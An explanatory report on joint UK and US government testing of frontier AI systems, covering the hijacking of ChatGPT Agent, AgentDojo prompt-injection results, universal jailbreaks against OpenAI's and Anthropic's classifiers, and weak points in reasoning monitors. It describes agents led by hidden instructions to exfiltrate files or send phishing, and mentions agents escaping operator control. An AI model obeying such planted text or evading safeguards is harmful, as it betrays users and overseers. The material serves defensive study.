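# Joint government and industry security testing of frontier AI models as a source of best practices

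## How governments and AI companies test models together

Joint testing of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is security testing in which a government body and the model's developer cooperate, usually with access that outsiders lack. The arrangement dates from November 2023, when companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed to let government agencies test their next models before and after release, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Two agencies have done most of this testing since: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a US centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

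Both governments and companies want the results to help developers who took no part in the tests. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) lists best practices in measurement and the development of standards among the aims. A best practice is a way of working that somebody recommends from experience, and nobody is obliged to follow it. A standard is a published specification, agreed through a recognised process, against which an assessor can check conformity. When a joint test ends, most of what it has produced is a list of problems with one company's system, rather than best practices or standards.

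### Four things to test

"Testing a model" can mean four rather different jobs, and a good result in one is no guide to the other three.

A capability test measures what a model can do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes a common format for testing hacking skills. Testers give the model software tools and a target computer, and the model has to find a "flag", a piece of data hidden on that computer. Software can score the attempt. Harder versions simulate every step of an attack on a network. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multi-step attack simulations from end to end, according to the institute's list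 of its publications. Evaluators often want the model's protections switched off for these tests, because a refusal doesn't show what the model can do.

Joint tests also cover safeguards, which are measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as a filter on its inputs and outputs. The testers largely assume that the model has dangerous knowledge and try to get it past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such tests of Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system the company uses.

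People usually use a model as part of a product that also includes a browser, saved logins, permissions and ordinary software. In July 2025 the US centre worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. A security flaw in the software around a model can matter as much as anything the model does, and questioning the model alone would not expose it.

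The fourth and last area tested is the company's own computer systems, including the machines that hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters, so a developer could do well in the first three areas and still lose control of its model through a weakness here. Testers try to break into these systems much as they would at any firm with secrets to protect, and they don't need to query the model.

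### Attacks, and how to count them

Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. For example, a developer might invite a biologist to try to get forbidden advice about pathogens out of a chatbot and report each success. UK AISI's experts either work through the steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets. The work is slow and expensive, and the institute noted that its testers usually try each scenario only once.

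A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a model's safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many harmful requests. For example, a fictional framing that gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question about poisons might also work for explosives and malicious software, with only the question changed. Testers value universal jailbreaks because finding one exposes so much. AISI had found them in every system it had tested, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a trade association's summary. Given that record, the effort it took to find a jailbreak is a more useful measure than whether one exists.

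An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as browsing websites or sending email. Agent hijacking means taking over an agent through instructions hidden in material it reads. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy an inbox, and the agent might obey a line in one of the emails telling it to forward all invoices to a stranger. Agent hijacking is also called indirect prompt injection. Anthropic uses the shorter term "prompt injection" more broadly, for hidden instructions that trick a model into behaviour its designer did not intend, and applies it to attacks on safeguards as well.

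The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted under stated conditions. If a planted email works in 20 of 40 trials, the rate is 50%. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a rate of about 50% for the government's attack on ChatGPT Agent. The rate depends heavily on the conditions, including how many tries the attacker gets. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With five tries, that chance is about 97% when p is 50%, and about 41% when p is 10%. Two testers can therefore correctly report very different rates for the same weakness if they allow different numbers of tries.

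### The two institutes and their agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023. In April 2024, it and the US AI Safety Institute agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. The US institute signed its first agreements with developers that August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI would provide major new models before and after public release, and the institute would work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements in return. Results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet were published in November 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed in December.

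In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

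NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the fullest short account of how the American side works. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it could measure their underlying capabilities. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. These arrangements let testers see much more than outside researchers can, but they also mean that much of what the testers learn concerns models nobody else can examine, and some of it may be classified.

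Britain widened its arrangements over the same period. A December 2025 memorandum between the government and Google DeepMind promised AISI a fuller exchange of technical information. Google DeepMind (2025) said this would include access to its proprietary models and data, as well as joint publications. In May 2026, Microsoft reached agreements with AISI and its American counterpart. The American agreement comes closer to a common method than a promise of access does because, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it involves building shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for evaluation.

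Cooperation is voluntary, so a company can decline to have a particular model tested. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. AISI had tested the previous version. Neither side said the relationship was over, and nobody publicly explained why this version was different.

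The American names changed again on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Under the order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on websites and in reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, but may leave older documents as they are. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. "SI" in an American document from late 2026 therefore means the same technology as "AI" in an earlier one, and does not imply that a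 model has passed some threshold.

Under either name, the centre has no power of its own to compel a test. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate as making voluntary agreements, leading unclassified evaluations, developing guidelines and best practices, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The centre also has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, which followed a June 2026 executive order.

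### Why each side takes part

UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute works with developers to help governments understand the risks better and to make the companies' systems more secure. AISI's 2024 paper adds another purpose, which is to check independently what companies claim about their own models. The American centre also wants to know where the United States stands in international competition.

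Joint testing gives companies access to expertise that is hard to hire. Anthropic pointed to the governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and how. OpenAI said the benefits included finding problems it might otherwise have missed, building trust in its products and widening adoption of AI. Companies also have a political motive. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argued for a stronger CAISI and a single national safety regime in which the federal government leads testing of the most advanced systems. A developer that already works well with the federal tester has an obvious reason to prefer that outcome.

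Almost none of these motives depends on publication. The company can fix the flaws and the government can learn from the testing even if no third party reads about it. Companies wrote the first detailed accounts of joint safeguard and product testing, which appeared in September 2025, and both NIST and AISI referred readers to the companies' websites for details. These accounts are unusually frank, but the companies being tested chose what to include.

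### From a finding to a standard

Turning a successful attack into a rule that an auditor can apply takes five steps: a finding, a fix, a general lesson, a published practice and a standard. Something can be lost at each step.

A finding is a particular failure under particular conditions. Testers miss many failures because they run out of time or lack the access to see them. In its 2024 paper, UK AISI estimated that a light, automated round of testing takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that full expert red-teaming takes several weeks. It named tight timelines before release as a key difficulty. Classified findings might not be shared any further.

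The company then fixes the weaknesses, which can be very quick. OpenAI fixed those in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. But a patch may block one route of attack and leave the underlying fault in place. Anthropic said it patched some weaknesses one by one, but after government testers built a universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of attack. It is hard for outsiders to tell which kind of repair a company has made unless the testers try again and report the result.

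Most of what a joint test could teach other developers is probably lost at the step of drawing general lessons, which hold for systems other than the one tested. The reason a fix worked may lie in a design that the company keeps secret, and some of the attacks on Anthropic's filters exploited features specific to those filters, so another developer could not know how much carries over. Companies can also share lessons privately. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, jointly built a filter for nuclear-related misuse, and Anthropic committed in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This helps other large developers but may not help a small firm or a university laboratory.

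Publishing the lessons of joint testing makes them available to everyone. In October 2026, CAISSI and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls, drawing partly on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Published guidance usually leaves out detail because a full description of an attack would also show readers how to carry it out. As a result, readers may be unable to see which test supports which piece of advice, or how strongly. A November 2026 news report, which survives on the aggregator Head Topics as *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, described a centre without a permanent director that had stopped releasing its regular safety assessments. The halt cannot have covered everything, because the incident practices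 came out that autumn, and on 24 November CAISSI published a draft on measuring "SI-driven uplift", roughly the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. NIST announced that comments on the draft are open until 22 February 2027.

Even in final form, such a document would be guidance. To become a standard, it would have to go through a recognised process, which the private sector leads in the United States. A task group in NIST's AI consortium writes "zero drafts", early texts for standards bodies to work from, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, and there are proposals for new bodies to do this work. Models change while participants negotiate, and the need for agreement tends to favour wording that everyone can accept. The wording must also be specific enough to check. "Test your safeguards thoroughly before release" is sound advice,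 but an assessor could not check compliance until somebody had specified the attacks, the number of attempts and the level of access. In 2024, UK AISI thought the science was not yet mature enough for an independent test to certify that a system is safe.

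## The US government's security test of ChatGPT Agent

Under its August 2024 agreement with OpenAI, CAISI had been measuring what the company's models could do in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology. In July 2025, it tested whether an outsider could make a finished product, ChatGPT Agent, act against its user. OpenAI called the work a preliminary step into a new area of red-teaming. ChatGPT Agent can act on websites where the user is already logged in, so anyone who takes control of it may also be able to use those accounts.

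CAISI's team had expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agent security. OpenAI gave the team early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them learn how its parts fitted together, and they later attacked the version released to customers.

The team found two new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI describes as traditional cyber vulnerabilities, the kind that software without AI can also have. CAISI first thought they were useless to an attacker because the product's other security measures blocked their use. After more analysis, the team bypassed those measures by combining the two vulnerabilities with agent hijacking. The full attack also bypassed several AI-based protections and worked about half the time.

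Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach during the session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites the user had logged in to. For example, a user who was logged in to email and sent the agent to compare hotel prices might have exposed the email account. The control would have lasted only for the session, but the attacker could have done lasting harm in that time by stealing files or sending messages.

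CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI presents this as an example of using AI for security testing, though it doesn't explain how much the agent contributed.

CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Given that speed, OpenAI probably repaired the software flaws and left much of the agent's general susceptibility to hijacking in place. Repairing one software flaw can stop a chained attack, because every step has to work, but hidden instructions may still be able to hijack the agent. Hijacking is much harder to fix. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data into a single input, and attackers exploit the lack of separation. OpenAI has since trained an automated attacker to keep searching for new prompt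 injections against a browser agent, which suggests that one repair did not solve the problem.

### CAISI's earlier study of hijacking tests

In January 2025, before it tested ChatGPT Agent, CAISI published a separate study of hijacking under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute. The study used agents powered by an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. That model is long out of date and its scores are no guide to current agents, but the study still shows how much a score depends on how testers obtain it.

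The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings in which people might use an agent: an office workspace, travel, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task to do for its user, but the material it reads while doing that task contains instructions to do a second, malicious one. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

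CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding malicious tasks that would do more damage. They tried to make the agent download and run an untrusted program on a stand-in for the user's computer, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. Hijacks frequently worked for all three kinds of attack, none of which AgentDojo had covered before. NIST concluded that researchers need to keep extending the test frameworks they share.

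The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded against the model 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model using a random sample of the workspace tasks, and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back, to check that the attacks didn't work only on the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's setup.

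A developer who had run only the ready-made attacks would have badly misjudged the model's security. Evaluators should therefore write new attacks for each new system. CAISI repeated this point in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, its account of a later public hijacking contest.

CAISI also measured how repeated attempts affected the success rate of five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The 80% rate means that some attacks kept failing however often the testers repeated them. Testers therefore need to make repeated attempts, because it is risky to calculate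 a persistent attacker's success from the average rate on a single attempt.

The average also combined attacks that differed widely in harm. Getting the agent to run a malicious script worked often and could enable many further attacks. Large-scale data theft worked less often, but NIST argued that developers should still guard against it because it would do far more damage than an unwanted email. If evaluators publish a separate success rate for each task, readers can weigh how likely each attack is to succeed against the damage it would do.

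OpenAI gives its figure for ChatGPT Agent without most of this information, including the number of trials and the number of attempts allowed in each. Ten successes in 20 trials and 100 successes in 200 both make 50%, but at the usual 95% confidence level the first result is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%, and the second with about 43% to 57%. Any of those rates would have justified an urgent repair, but they would not all support the same conclusion about whether ChatGPT Agent was safer than a competitor's product.

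### Testing software and model flaws together

The January study measured whether an agent with simulated tools would follow a malicious instruction. In July, CAISI tested a real product with its own defences, where hijacking was one step in a longer attack and the severity of each flaw depended on the others.

OpenAI has not published how the flaws fitted together, but a hypothetical example shows how testers can miss such a combination. Suppose an agent's software has a flaw in a part that only the agent can reach. A software tester might reasonably rate the flaw as minor because an outsider cannot get to it. A model tester might find that hidden text can steer the agent to that part of the software, and reasonably rate this as minor too because it seems to do no harm. Only someone who combined the two findings would see that they make a serious attack possible.

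OpenAI credits the discovery to the mix of skills on CAISI's team. That is plausible, but a single test without a comparison group can't show how software specialists alone would have done. The mix of skills also wasn't enough by itself, since the team initially thought the flaws were harmless and succeeded because it went back to them. A test plan therefore needs time for combining minor findings as well as people from both fields. Developers would also be wise to recheck old "unexploitable" flaws whenever an agent gains a new tool or somebody discovers a new way to hijack it.

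The research organisation FAR.AI also tested ChatGPT Agent, spending 40 hours on it and finding three partial vulnerabilities, according to the trade news site VentureBeat. Its researchers warned that the product's safety mechanisms relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, so an attacker who compromised the monitoring might defeat them all at once. The two teams may have been looking for different things, but CAISI's attack chain did get past several AI-based protections, which makes the warning more persuasive. Ordinary restrictions on what an agent can reach are valuable because they can still work when hidden text has manipulated both the agent and the model monitoring it.

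### What another company could use

A company with its own agent could copy much of how CAISI and OpenAI worked. It could let testers study the design before release and attack the finished product afterwards. It could put software and model specialists on one team, let them use the agent as a research tool, and have engineers ready to act on their reports. None of this depends on proprietary details of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says its own safeguards for agents drew on lessons from another area, earlier red-teaming against biological misuse, some of it by AISI.

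The same company could learn that this kind of combination is possible, but it could not check its own product for the flaws that CAISI found. OpenAI hasn't said which parts of the software they affected, which protections failed, or what it changed. It also hasn't said whether CAISI attacked the product again after the repair, or whether anyone looked for signs that real attackers had already used the flaws.

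Withholding some of this is reasonable, since the hijacking step might have worked against other companies' agents. The case for secrecy is weaker for the two software flaws. Software makers commonly publish a short notice after fixing a vulnerability, giving its type, the affected component and its severity. This is less necessary for an online service, where customers don't have to install the fix themselves, but other developers could have learned from a notice which components to inspect, without being given a working attack.

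Almost all the evidence also comes from OpenAI, whose product was at fault. The company had an interest in presenting the episode as a success for cooperation, and did so in its post. But it also disclosed that the government's attack worked about half the time, which it had no obvious reason to invent. NIST confirmed in September 2025 that CAISI's research had led to concrete security improvements, but added no technical detail. Press coverage was not an independent check either. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* relied on OpenAI's post for its account of the test. It also reported that OpenAI's engineers at first believed the flaws were useless, whereas OpenAI attributes that belief to CAISI.

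The January study was far more useful to outsiders in this respect, because CAISI released its improvements to AgentDojo as open-source code that other laboratories could use to test their own agents. CAISI could do this because the environments were simulated and the framework was already public. Tests of commercial products will rarely allow that much openness, but the testers could still publish the number of trials, the attempts allowed and the results for each kind of harm.

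### Later NIST guidance on agent security

In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites the hijacking study but does not mention the ChatGPT Agent test. It acknowledges that agents share some risks with other software, such as flaws in authentication or memory management, but sets these aside to focus on risks that come from the model. This division makes some sense because plenty of guidance on ordinary software flaws already exists. But the ChatGPT Agent test showed that hijacking could turn ordinary flaws into a serious attack, and a tester who follows the division too strictly could miss that.

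In NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, CAISI described risks that arise from combining a model's outputs with the functions of software, which was a little closer to what the test had found. CAISI also asked for views on how to assess a particular agent system and where existing cybersecurity practices might not fit.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found widespread agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to give guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

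Other NIST work addresses parts of the problem. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do, which bears directly on the danger of an attacker impersonating a user. The centre also sought advice on controls against prompt injection, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reported. In November, a NIST workshop report warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

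NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) covers incidents in which agents escape their operators' controls, and is less applicable to the ChatGPT Agent test. It does recommend that organisations red-team their controls with both people and AI systems, much as CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent to help attack ChatGPT Agent. But the agencies define a control incident as one in which nobody instructed the agent to take the harmful action, and they count an attacker's prompt injection as an instruction. The attack on ChatGPT Agent would therefore fall outside the definition.

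A rule on combined testing would fit more naturally in NIST's planned "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security and privacy controls to particular kinds of AI system. NIST has proposed one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. As of 20 October 2026, fifteen months after the ChatGPT Agent test, both were still proposals, and the only outline NIST had posted was for predictive AI.

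## Repeated testing of misuse safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, two months before CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. The published account of CAISI's attack ends with a fix, while UK AISI's work consisted largely of attacking again after each fix. UK AISI and OpenAI did not tie this work to the launch of either product.

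### How AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards

AISI's team, which combined red-teamers with biosecurity specialists, was looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave it five kinds of access that the public doesn't have. The testers could attack prototypes of safeguards before release. They could use "helpful-only" versions of the models, with some guardrails removed, and read OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. They could also see the chain of thought (written intermediate reasoning) of the models that monitor conversations, which helped them work out why a monitor had missed something. OpenAI also switched off some protections and penalties during the tests so the team could probe one component at a time.

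The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again, sometimes using a configuration that OpenAI had built for the next round. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says it responded by making engineering changes to the product, correcting how its systems carried out its enforcement policy, and further training some of its classifiers, the models that sort text into harmful and harmless.

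The engineering changes addressed settings that let harmful inputs and outputs through without triggering moderation. Because this text never reached the classifier, improving the classifier would not have solved the problem.

OpenAI also kept the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against its monitors and used them to measure improvements to the monitors. Any developer could do the same with little effort, but reusing old attacks does not replace testing with new ones, as the AgentDojo study showed.

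By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI thought the full system was substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks that got past every layer, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. Outside a test, those flags would probably have led OpenAI to ban the attacker before the attack was ready. OpenAI gives no figures for the change, such as how many hours an attack took in May and in August, or how soon a ban would have come. It also ran three other testing campaigns on its biological safeguards, totalling more than 5,000 hours, so AISI's work can't account for all the improvement.

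### What the testers found in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs. The "constitution" is a written description of which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Anthropic uses it to generate many artificial examples and trains the classifiers on them, so it can cover a new danger by changing the description and generating more examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The answer classifier ran while the model was writing, so it could stop an answer partway through.

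CAISI and AISI attacked several versions of this system, some of them before Anthropic deployed it on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In early versions, misleading text planted in a conversation could make the classifiers miss harmful content entirely, and Anthropic patched those weaknesses. The testers also disguised harmful content in various ways, and Anthropic made the classifiers better at recognising it. One universal jailbreak of this sort led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards.

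The government teams later built software that automatically improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. In September 2025 Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards. The two institutes also questioned Anthropic's wider reasoning, including how it monitored models after release and what evidence supported its assumptions about attackers.

### From the findings to a published design

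Anthropic published a new classifier design in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the old system used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers, so it could miss answers that look harmless without the request. The new "exchange classifier" checks the two together. Government testers had reported weaknesses of the same kind, and the paper thanks AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions. It doesn't specify who found which weaknesses, so the link between the government tests and the redesign is likely but not documented.

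The exchange classifier took about 50% more computing power to run than the old pair. Anthropic reduced this by running a light check on everything first and sending only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. In the final version, the light check is a "linear probe". As a model writes, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm: p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example using Google's open Gemma 3 models, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about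 8 billion.

The probe has to classify conversations before they finish, but its training labels apply to whole conversations, and a harmful conversation may begin innocently. Ordinary training would teach the probe to flag innocent openings. Anthropic's researchers instead averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight in training to the places where it predicted harm most confidently.

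Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries, down from the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025.

Red-teamers in a bounty programme, which pays people for successful attacks, tried to break each version. An attack counts as serious in the table if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

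| Version | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Running cost (old pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

The cost saving is very large. The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it appears from the falling rate, because the counts are so small. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious attacks on average, and there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

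Some attackers are also more dangerous than bounty hunters. No bounty hunter found an attack on the two-stage system that answered all eight questions in comparable detail. But experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort, as Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote. A good record against bounty hunters is therefore weak evidence of how well the final system would withstand an expert team.

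A jailbreak can also make the model's answers less accurate. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack on the old classifiers and 49% under another. Testers who report only whether the model complied will miss this loss of accuracy, and may treat a nearly useless jailbreak as equal to a dangerous one.

For other developers, the paper is probably the most useful document from the testing at either company. It explains the design, training method and costs in enough detail for a competent team to build something similar. OpenAI uses the same general approach, running a fast check for biological topics before a more expensive monitor.

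### A nuclear classifier meant for other companies

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started earlier and was more secret. NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of testing, Anthropic and NNSA began building a classifier to flag worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

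NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other all its evidence. NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA then checked the results, and the two sides repeated the cycle. This method of building a usable tool from a secret test may be easier to apply to other subjects than the classifier itself.

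Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8% of harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that the classifier labeled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as benign.

Missed prompts were the only errors, so the three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter in practice, because harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful conversation.

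The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which were then classed as harmless by a second tool that reviews flagged conversations in groups. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic has given no accuracy figures for real traffic.

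Anthropic offered the approach to the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for other developers, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool, but there is no public sign that any has. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published five months later, mentions classifiers only as one possible safeguard and reports substantial uncertainty about what developers should deploy. It deals with theft and sabotage at civilian nuclear sites because the experts the Forum consulted thought it hard to make progress on weapons without classified information.

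The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page doesn't name anyone who has adopted the classifier either. The Forum publishes material on this subject only after careful review, so a member may have adopted it privately. But Anthropic's blueprint assumes that each developer will work with NNSA, which makes it much harder to follow than a published design.

Some critics doubt that the classifier is needed. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argues that a model can't reveal nuclear secrets it never learned. That is a fair point about secrets, but a model might also help by gathering and explaining public information. The Forum raised this concern about attacks on nuclear sites, but also said that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the nuclear material, more than the knowledge. NNSA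 presumably had reasons for wanting a classifier, but they rest on tests that outsiders can't examine.

### How strong the safeguards were by 2026

In UK AISI's tests, the strongest safeguards became much harder to break. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse in one system. In a different leading system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Both attacks achieved a high rate of compliance, and AISI says its universal jailbreaks generally extract answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. Some attacks evidently degrade answers much less than the two that Anthropic measured.

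Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads an AISI red team, reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack, so more capable models were not reliably safer. AISI attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences.

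In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It then tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that, in six hours of work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

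In a more encouraging result that July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

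FAR.AI's result doesn't contradict AISI's, because FAR.AI left out the more complex and expensive attacks that AISI specialises in. The best safeguards now seem to stop people who rely on known techniques. An expert team with time to develop new ones is much harder to stop, and AISI spent only six hours on GPT-5.5.

### Whether continuing collaboration beats a single test

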